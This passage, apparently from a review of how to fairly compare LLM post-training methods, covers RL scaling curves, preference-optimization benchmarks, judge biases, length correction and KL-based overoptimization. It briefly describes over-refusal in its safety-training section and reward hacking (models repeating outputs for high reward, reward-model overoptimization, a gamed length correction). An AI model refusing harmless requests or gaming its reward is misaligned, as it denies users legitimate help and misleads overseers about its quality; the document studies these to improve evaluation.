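Two hypothetical methods, E and F, show how a ranking can change with compute. Both start at 30% and have $B = 1$. Method E has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. Method F has a ceiling of 60% but reaches half its gain only after 4,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours, E leads by 40% to 36%. The curves cross at 5,000 GPU-hours, and after 16,000 F leads by 54% to 49%.

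Khatri and colleagues found two settings for which a short comparison would have picked the worse option. Allowing the model to generate 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Small batches looked better at first, but larger ones later overtook them.

Many popular techniques, such as different ways of averaging the loss, mostly affected how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling. A few choices appeared to raise the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. But this change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once Khatri and colleagues had combined it with their other improvements in a recipe called ScaleRL, and the choice of loss function also mattered less in that recipe. Researchers who test a new loss with the precision fix against a baseline without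 it could therefore attribute the fix's benefit to the new loss.

The fitted curves predicted later progress well for stable methods. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so smaller differences between two methods' ceilings mean little. The curves predicted performance on new problems from the training dataset, which is easier than predicting performance on other tasks.

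Cheng and colleagues tried the curve on other tasks in October 2026. They fitted it to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. They also fitted a simpler curve with no ceiling, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable.

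After that, the run trained only on mathematics was closer to the curve that has no ceiling, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as Khatri and colleagues' curve predicts. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

Ranking methods by their estimated ceilings is risky when the runs are short. If a curve with no ceiling fits the data equally well, the data can't show where the ceiling is. Researchers with a small budget can still plot both methods' scores against compute, using checkpoints saved during their existing runs. If the lines are converging when training stops, they can claim that the leading method learns faster, but not that it will end up better.

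## Do preference-training methods still differ when treated equally?

Preference optimization is well suited to testing how much of a method's published lead remains under equal treatment, because dozens of methods learn from the same kind of data and differ from DPO mainly in their loss. When researchers recently trained many of them side by side, most differences between well-tuned methods were small. One larger difference remained, and the studies aren't precise enough to show that the others are zero.

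### Eight methods in one procedure

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, put eight methods through the same two stages, SFT followed by preference training. Six of the methods already worked that way. The developers of the other two, ORPO and ASFT, had designed them to start from a base model and do both jobs at once. Their losses add an SFT term on the better answer to a term that learns from the pair:

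$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(y_w, y_l)$$

Gorbatovski and colleagues dropped the first term and ran SFT as a separate stage. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for answer length.

| Starting point and loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, both terms | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT model, both terms | 13.4% | 11.4% |
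| SFT model, preference term only | 24.1% | 16.4% |

In the second row, which serves as a control, ORPO started from an SFT model but kept the SFT term in its loss, and its score didn't improve. Without that term, ORPO matched DPO, which scored 23.4%. A comparison against the original ORPO would have put DPO 8.6 points ahead. Models that skipped the separate SFT stage did substantially worse, but training on 5–10% of the 208,000 SFT conversations was enough to reach at least 95% of the score from using all of them.

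The original ORPO and ASFT also have no $\beta$. Both score an answer by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the typical probability of its tokens. Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied this score by a tuned $\beta$, which raised ORPO's win rate by a further 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. When a 3-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. With $\beta$ left at 1, ASFT would have won about 44% of those comparisons, not far above the SFT model's 36%.

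For the main comparison, they searched at least six values of $\beta$ and, with some exceptions, four learning rates for each method. In the next table, the chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the summary column gives win rates against reference summaries, and the maths columns give average accuracy on six tests.

| Method | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Summaries, Llama 3B | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, Qwen2.5-14B |
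|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 92.6 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 91.8 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 91.4 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 87.2 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

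Every method scores far higher than SFT in every column. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the top four methods are within 1.4 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8.

SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points there, whereas Meng and colleagues reported leads of 3.8 to 6.4 points on the same benchmark. DPO did best with a $\beta$ of 0.003, far below its usual 0.1, so a wider hyperparameter search for DPO may explain part of the smaller lead. The models and training details also differed. SimPO still led by 2.5 points on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark.

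### Comparing two answers or scoring each one

The top four methods on the larger Llama have something in common. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that their loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise. They push the better answer's score up and the worse answer's score down in separate terms. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two scores, the general forms are

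$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}} = \phi(r_w - r_l) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pointwise}} = \psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$$

ORPO and ASFT make the cleanest comparison, because both use log-odds as the score. With $\beta = 1$, their preference terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

Suppose the better answer to a prompt scores 2 and the worse one scores 1. ORPO's loss is 0.31 and ASFT's is 1.44. If training lowers both scores by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the gap between them stays the same and so does ORPO's loss, but ASFT's loss falls to 0.95. ASFT therefore rewards the model for moving both scores even when this doesn't improve the ranking.

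Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this extra work uses up some of the model's capacity. On the larger Llama, ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points, and the pairwise methods beat the pointwise ones by 5.1 points on average. All four pairwise methods also beat all four pointwise ones on Mistral 7B and on maths with Qwen2.5-14B, where the average difference was 1.5 points.

The difference nearly disappears elsewhere. On the smaller Llama it was 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, and a pointwise method was best for summaries. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task is for the model. When the task is easy, a model trained with a pointwise method has enough capacity to do the extra work and still rank the answers well. When the task is very hard, the model can't do the extra work anyway, so neither type of method has an advantage. The difference should therefore appear on tasks of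 intermediate difficulty.

A toy experiment with tiny neural networks showed roughly this pattern. The explanation is still hard to test on language models because nobody independently measured how hard the real tasks were. For example, the maths gap grew between 7 and 14 billion parameters. That fits the theory if the task was too hard for the smaller model, but a shrinking gap could have fit just as easily.

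The gap is unlikely to come from lucky tuning. On the larger Llama, the researchers tried only seven settings for SimPO and 18 each for DPO and IPO, but 36 for NCA. Averaging each method's three best settings also left every pairwise method ahead of every pointwise one. The range of the search is a bigger concern, because DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tried and three of the pointwise methods did best at the lowest. A wider search might therefore widen or narrow the gap.

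The score a method uses can also matter, not just whether it is pairwise or pointwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested another score, based on forward KL divergence, in both forms. On Qwen2.5-14B, the pairwise version again did better, reaching 28.4% against 27.5% for the pointwise version, but it was still 4.4 points behind DPO and below all four pointwise methods in the table. Choosing between DPO's score and log-odds made no consistent difference, but a poor score can lower results more than the pointwise form does.

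The ranking also depends on the starting checkpoint. ASFT beat the other pointwise methods, as well as ORPO and SimPO, when the SFT stage used only 3% of its data, but it was the weakest method on the larger Llama when the SFT stage used all the data.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li tested more losses with much less tuning. Of the study's roughly 240 runs, 100 trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with DPO and 19 other methods, using five seeds per method. The test was GSM8K.

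| Method | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

(The table leaves out 13 methods with smaller differences from DPO than AlphaPO's.)

None of the methods was significantly better than DPO after correcting for 19 comparisons, which lowered the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. Only SimPO was significantly worse, and Li had trained it with settings far from the recommended ones. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

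The data don't rule out a worthwhile improvement from ORPO. Before the correction, the means and standard deviations of the runs give a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points for ORPO's lead. ORPO failed the stricter test, so it hasn't been shown to be better, but this doesn't show that ORPO and DPO are equally good. Li also states that five seeds were enough to detect a one-point difference with 80% probability, which can't be right when DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

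ORPO's SFT term may explain its lead, if that lead is real. In Li's main comparison, SFT alone reached 54.4% on the same task and model, slightly above ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the SFT term limited ORPO's performance in chat, so the term may help on one task and hurt on another.

The results also warrant caution because they come from a single-author preprint that used one model family and one training task. A bug in the training code also kept the seed from changing the order of the data. Li fixed the bug and repeated some of the other experiments, but in the test of 20 methods, 12 had exactly the same final loss on all five seeds. Their accuracies still varied between seeds, and it is unclear why.

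The fixed settings are probably the largest problem. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' maths experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the best $\beta$ ranged from 0.0003 for Cal-DPO to 20 for SimPO. Li reports signs of unstable training in three methods, including Cal-DPO. Two of the three still scored above DPO, which suggests that better settings might have raised them further. But tuning takes a lot of compute. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 15,600, partly because they tuned every method.

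### Does the ranking depend on the model's size?

Li's most striking result is that the ranking reversed between models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with SFT falling from best to worst and SimPO rising from worst to best. Li scored GSM8K answers with both a strict and a flexible extractor.

| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% | – |
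| SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The 3B results are a poor basis for ranking the methods. All three lowered the model's flexible scores by about 20 points, and the strict scores mostly reflect whether the model used the required format.

SimPO's first place on the 7B model seems to reflect more than answer format, even though the flexible extractor puts it fourth of five. An answer that passes the strict test is correct, so SimPO must have solved at least 85.8% of the problems, and the flexible extractor evidently picked up the wrong number from some of its answers. If we take the higher of the two scores for each method, the order is the same as with the strict extractor, but SimPO's lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.8 over DPO and from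 9.4 to 5.5 over SFT.

These leads also rest on effectively one run per method, because Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seed bug. After the fix, two DPO runs on the 3B model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. A lead of 0.8 or even 2.0 points is therefore weak evidence that SimPO is better than DPO.

The change in SFT's position is more believable. SFT beat all four preference methods on the 1.5B model and lost to all of them on the 7B model. Size may not be the direct cause, since SFT trained on the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods trained on answers the models generated. A model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to gain from imitating the dataset.

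Li also trained the 7B model only with LoRA. To check whether this affected the results, Li ran three methods on the 3B model with both LoRA and full training, and the scores differed by less than 2 points. This is some reassurance, but the 3B model mostly fails to format its answers, so the test can't show that LoRA made no difference at 7B.

Gorbatovski and colleagues provide better evidence that size matters, because they tuned their methods at each model size. On AlpacaEval 2, pairwise and pointwise methods differed by up to 5 points on the 8B Llama, a difference that testing only the 3B model would have missed. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic researchers had already found in 2022 that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered small models' scores on standard benchmarks but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion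 parameters.

### The ranking on other tasks

The differences in Li's study almost disappeared on tests the models had not trained for. With the 1.5B model, scores for SFT, three preference methods and a version of GRPO differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, which has harder problems. The scores were similarly close on a set of general reasoning tests.

Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the trained task. However, none of the methods changed the general reasoning score by more than 0.3 points. If training on school maths doesn't improve a model's general reasoning, every method will get about the same score, even if the methods differ. Such a test can detect damage to other abilities, but it can't rank methods by how much they improve a model.

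In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks and likewise found that the benefit of preference training depended on the task. Preference training improved mathematical problem-solving but brought only limited gains on complex reasoning. A comparison should therefore include tasks on which at least one method clearly improves on the starting checkpoint.

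Averages over many tasks can also hide differences. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison on five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points, but it was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better on safety, but nearly all of that lead came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena 2023. Training on that dataset with DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO lowered it only to 79.4. On each of the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

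### Comparing preference losses with reinforcement learning

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, made a broader comparison of 17 algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, DPO and several older reinforcement learning methods. They gave each algorithm the same search over three hyperparameters with three values each, and chose the hyperparameters after talking to the methods' inventors. They did more than 3,500 runs, all training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models either to summarise Reddit posts or to give helpful and harmless answers.

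The top group contained IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE and a method that trains the model to imitate its own best-of-N answers, but not PPO. Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, found PPO ahead of DPO on all five datasets. The versions of DPO used may explain the difference. Spangher and colleagues used an online version that collects new preferences as the model changes, whereas Ivison and colleagues used the standard version, which learns from a fixed dataset. Training on fresh answers from the current model may account for a large part of PPO's advantage, and online DPO does this too. Two studies reporting results for "DPO" may therefore be testing quite different methods.

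The study can't reliably rank the algorithms within the top group. Each model's win rate against the SFT model came from 200 prompts and a judge that was right about 70% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are equally likely in both directions, a true win rate of $w$ appears as

$$0.7w + 0.3(1 - w) = 0.3 + 0.4w$$

A true difference of 10 points between two algorithms would therefore show up as only 4 points. The standard error of a single win rate is about 3.5 points with 200 prompts, so even a true 10-point difference could easily go unnoticed.

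Spangher and colleagues also note that some models earned high rewards by repeating the same output, and that focused tuning of one algorithm might beat their results. The best settings often used the lowest learning rate searched, so the range of learning rates may have been too narrow.

Li found much larger differences among online reinforcement learning algorithms. On the 1.5B model, a version of GRPO that works token by token reached 58.0% on GSM8K, while GSPO, which treats each answer as a unit, reached 39.6%. CISPO lowered the model's score to 5.2%, from 31.2% before training.

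These numbers probably reflect the implementation more than the losses. The GSPO and CISPO scores come from checkpoints saved after the first of three epochs. In the CISPO runs, clipping affected 73–85% of the updates, and the KL divergence was no longer a valid number. The CISPO loss can clearly work, since Khatri and colleagues chose it for their ScaleRL recipe, which trained stably.

### How much does the data matter?

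Ivison and colleagues also trained one SFT model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. The model's average score was 56.8 before this training and between 51.5 and 61.0 after it, depending on the dataset. Two of the datasets with human judgements from Chatbot Arena lowered the score, mostly because the model did worse on safety.

Comparing this 9.5-point range with PPO's average lead of 0.7 points would be unfair, because the best and worst of 14 options will usually be further apart than two options are. On the five datasets that Ivison and colleagues used with both algorithms, the choice of dataset changed DPO's and PPO's scores by up to 6.3 points each, while the choice of algorithm changed the score by at most 1.2 points.

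More data did not explain the difference, since training on HelpSteer's roughly 9,000 pairs produced almost the same score as training on HH-RLHF's roughly 159,000. The labels mattered even when the answers stayed the same. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall rating and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the better answer by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as the average benefit of replacing DPO with PPO.

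### Are the methods equivalent, or are the tests too weak?

The scores may be similar because the algorithms do almost the same thing once researchers tune them properly, or because the experiments are too noisy and narrow to detect the differences.

The case that methods really do perform similarly is strongest for pairwise losses trained on a fixed set of preferences. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a 7.4-point gap between ORPO and ASFT, so their experiment would probably have detected a similar gap between ORPO and DPO. The four pairwise methods scored close together on two sizes of Llama and on maths, after a search that covered very different values of $\beta$. Switching between them on tasks like these would probably gain at most a point or two.

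None of these studies can rule out a difference of a point or two, which could still matter to a developer. Li's results are compatible with an even larger benefit from ORPO, and the judge in Spangher and colleagues' study would have hidden differences several times that size. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter, then make enough runs to rule out anything larger, which none of these studies did.

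The evidence that these methods perform similarly is also weaker outside the conditions tested. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Gorbatovski and colleagues say their conclusions don't automatically extend to methods that collect new preferences during training. Their chat experiments used only UltraFeedback, the best of the 14 datasets in Ivison and colleagues' comparison. PPO's lead over DPO was larger on that dataset than on HH-RLHF, so the gaps between the eight methods might change with other data.

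## How should methods be compared when answers are judged by preference?

In chat evaluations, researchers mostly rank preference methods by their win rates against one fixed reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answers and also judges the tested model's answers against them, so the judge never compares two methods' answers directly. Researchers can instead have the judge compare the methods' answers head to head, which can produce a different winner.

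### A fixed reference or a direct comparison

The table shows two invented models, J and K, on three groups of prompts. The second column ranks the answers from best to worst, and the judge always follows that ranking.

| Share of prompts | Ranking of answers | J beats the reference? | K beats the reference? | Direct winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | K, J, reference | Yes | Yes | K |
| 20% | J, reference, K | Yes | No | J |
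| 40% | reference, K, J | No | No | K |
| All prompts | – | 60% | 40% | K, on 80% |

J leads by 20 points against the reference, but a user who saw both answers would choose K's four times out of five. Comparing each method with the reference shows only whether its answer is better or worse than the reference answer. When J and K both win or both lose, this doesn't show which answer is better, and those are the prompts on which K is better.

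Predicting the direct result from the two win rates requires an assumption. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into ratings, gives each model a single strength. If $w_{JK}$ is J's win rate against K and R is the reference, it implies

$$\frac{w_{JK}}{1-w_{JK}} = \frac{w_{JR}}{1-w_{JR}} \cdot \frac{1-w_{KR}}{w_{KR}}$$

For J and K, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which corresponds to a 69% win rate for J, but J's actual win rate is 20%.

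Real models seem to contradict the assumption much less. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Over the whole prompt set, it found no cycle in which model A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. In one of its examples, the win rate would be 68% under the assumption, and it was 72% in the judge's verdicts.

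Errors of that size still matter when models perform similarly. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the reference in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. Verdicts contradicted each other on 8.5% of prompts for three similar models, compared with 4.0% for three models that were far apart. Competing post-training methods usually produce similar models.

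A fixed reference lets researchers add a new model with a single comparison, and it makes results from different papers easier to compare, provided they use the same judge and prompts. Comparing eight methods directly with one another takes 28 pairings, while comparing each with a fixed reference takes eight. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each judged in both orders, that is 45,080 judgements instead of 12,880. But researchers who claim that their method beats DPO need only one direct pairing, between their method and DPO.

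The strength of the reference model also affects how well a comparison distinguishes methods. In the comparison of eight preference methods, all the 3-billion-parameter models had win rates between 10% and 12% on AlpacaEval 2. Most of their answers lost to GPT-4 Turbo's, so it is hard to tell which method came closer to matching it. A reference similar in strength to the tested models would separate the methods better.

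### What sways a judge besides quality

Judges often prefer an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge compares answers from methods J and K on 100 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. It chooses J's answer both times on 40 prompts and K's both times on 30. On the other 30, it chooses whichever answer comes first.

| How the researchers count | J's win rate |
|---|---|
| J always first | 70% |
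| J always second | 40% |
| Both orders, each reversed verdict worth half a win | 55% |
| Both orders, reversed verdicts dropped | 57% |

Reporting 55% is most sensible because it keeps all the prompts and favours neither model. Dropping the reversed verdicts exaggerates the lead, especially when there are many of them.

AlpacaEval instead picks the order at random for each prompt, which also gives 55% on average but adds noise. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, asking GPT-4 Turbo in both orders produced 17–44% fewer contradictory preferences than random ordering. Asking in both orders didn't help with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When that judge compared three models in pairs, changing the order reversed at least one of its three verdicts for more than 96% of prompts. Letting the judge declare a tie increased both position bias and contradictions.

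More recent judges still have these biases. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 4.74% preference for the first answer, while human judges had little preference for either position. The automatic judges also had a stronger bias towards longer answers than people did (17.3% compared with 12.9%). Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct the length bias, because it doesn't change how long they are.

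The wording of the judge's instructions can decide the winner. In the DPO paper's comparison of DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 chose DPO's only 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points. When the instructions also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54%. Human judges chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, so the authors used the second version for their main results. Without the human judgments, they would have had no good reason to prefer either prompt.

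Checking a judge against people takes a fair number of human labels. People agreed with one another on only 65% of the DPO and PPO pairs, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them, so a few dozen labels can't show whether a judge is accurate on closely matched methods. The labels should also come from the comparison the paper reports, because a judge that can tell a good model from a bad one may not be able to tell which of two similar models is better.

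A confident tone or fluent style can also bias a judge. Such a bias is easy to confuse with ordinary mistakes, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures 12 kinds of bias only on pairs that the judge originally got right. Because of these weaknesses, automatic judges have given high scores to outputs that ignored the question and repeated the same text every time.

Judges may also favour their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that this is hard to measure, because a judge could prefer its family's answers simply because they are better. Researchers can separate favouritism from quality by using tasks with checkable answers, or by seeing how the result changes with the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had three models compare answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

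| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's win rate | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 7.7 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 15.1 points |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 2.0 points |

All three judges put Claude ahead, and Dubois and colleagues emphasize that the ranking is stable. But the size of the lead varied by 13 points across judges, which is more than most differences between preference methods. Each model did better relative to the other when it was the judge.

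Self-preference may distort a comparison between two methods that start from the same checkpoint if one of them learned from the judge. Suppose J trains on preference labels from GPT-4 and K trains on labels from people. A GPT-4 judge may then favour J because it has learned GPT-4's preferences. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists a related bias, "preference leakage", in which judges favour particular model families. The judge in the final test should therefore come from a different family than the model that supplied the training answers, labels or rewards. The judge's own post-training data can also affect its judgements, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing self-preference by changing that data and the style of the answers.

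A panel of judges is a further safeguard, but only against biases that its members don't share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that automatic judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This suggests that judges can agree because they all rely on the same surface feature, though it doesn't show that they prefer long answers, since they were rating wordiness rather than quality.

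### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval's developers did not originally control for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Once the test became a public leaderboard, a model could raise its score substantially just by writing more. This is a particular problem for evaluating preference training, because rewarding length alone can produce much of the usual improvement.

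Dubois and colleagues estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For tested model $m$, reference model $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted chance of a win is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the models' general strength. The middle term contains the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from more length. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the $\psi$ terms allow it to affect the two models differently. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and average the predictions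 over all prompts.

For example, suppose the tested model's answer to a prompt is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, $\phi = 1$, and the regression predicts a 60% chance of winning. The value inside $\sigma$ is then 0.41, and the length term contributes tanh(1), or 0.76, to it. Removing that term leaves −0.36, which corresponds to a 41% chance of winning.

To test the correction, they asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives win rates against the ordinary GPT-4 Turbo.

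| Model | Uncorrected: concise / standard / detailed | Corrected: concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

The correction works very well for Mixtral and much less well for Claude 2.1, whose score still rises by 12 points from the concise version to the detailed one. Some of that rise may be justified, because a detailed answer can contain information that a concise one leaves out.

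Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests a real improvement over the old score, but the evidence is not conclusive (p = 0.07). The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For instance, a Mistral model trained with KTO dropped eight places, while an older, terser version of GPT-4 rose 20.

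The correction can still be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the short length and predicted many wins at equal length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

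Equal length may also not be the right basis for comparison. If a method teaches a model to include steps that users need, the answers get both longer and better, and the regression may remove part of a real improvement. Dubois and colleagues tested the correction only on AlpacaEval, which has fairly simple English instructions and one judge prompt. The correction also leaves other biases in place, though researchers can add a term for some of them, such as a preference for lists. A paper that uses the corrected win rate should also give the uncorrected one and the average length of each model's answers, so that readers can see how much the correction changed the result.

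### Quality and distance from the starting model

Besides producing longer answers, a method can raise its score by letting the model move further from its starting checkpoint, as measured by KL divergence. A model that moves further may lose useful abilities or start exploiting errors in its reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes with this distance. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, with either PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

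With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$, which governs the early gain, and $\beta$, which governs the later decline, differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

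Methods without a separate reward model follow a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, using seven values of $\beta$ (here the strength of the KL constraint, not the constant in Gao and colleagues' formulas). GPT-4's preference for the models' summaries rose and then fell as KL increased. Under loose constraints, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

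A comparison at one setting can therefore be misleading. Suppose two methods, G and H, have win rates of $50 + d(16 - 4d)$ and $50 + d(12 - 2d)$ per cent against their shared starting checkpoint.

| KL divergence | Method G | Method H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% |
| 4 | 66% | 66% |
| 9 | 62% | 68% |
| 16 | 50% | 66% |

G is better below a KL of 4 and H is better above it. A paper that compared them only at the strongest constraint would report that G wins by two points. At the weakest constraint, H would win by 16. H's best result is two points higher than G's, but H has moved more than twice as far from the starting model to reach it, so someone worried about side effects might reasonably choose G.

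Rafailov and colleagues found a case in which the ranking seems to depend on the KL. Adding a length penalty to DPO gave higher length-corrected win rates, but in the low-KL region the penalized model did worse than ordinary DPO. In the DPO paper's film-review experiment, by contrast, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, so the claim that it was better didn't depend on which KL was chosen for the comparison. Plotting reward or win rate against KL requires several runs per method at different strengths of constraint, although checkpoints saved during training can provide some of the points.

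Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL, the horizontal axis, to compare how much optimization two different algorithms have done. In their experiments, PPO had a far higher KL than best-of-N at a similar gold score. (The formula they used for best-of-N's KL is strictly an upper bound.) Some changes to a model increase its KL without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior. KL also adds up over the tokens in an answer. At 0.05 nats per token, 200-token answers have a KL of 10 nats and 400-token answers a KL of 20, so a method that makes answers longer looks more disruptive even if its KL per token is the same. A low KL is therefore only indirect evidence that a model has kept its other abilities, and it is better to test those abilities too.

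### Comparing methods for safety training

A safety score is especially easy to raise by making a model worse in other ways, because a model that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Helps with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 40% | 3% | 70% |
| Starting checkpoint with a safety system prompt | 15% | 7% | 70% |
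| SFT on refusals | 6% | 24% | 67% |
| SFT on refusals and helpful answers | 8% | 6% | 69% |
| New method | 5% | 21% | 66% |

A paper that reported only the first column could say that its method cut harmful answers from 40% to 5%. When all three columns are reported, SFT on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers looks like the better choice for most purposes, because it gives three more harmful answers per hundred harmful requests but 15 fewer refusals per hundred harmless ones. If a method has a setting that controls its caution, researchers can plot harmful answers against needless refusals and compare methods at the same refusal rate.

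The second row shows how much a system prompt, a few lines of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, could achieve without training.

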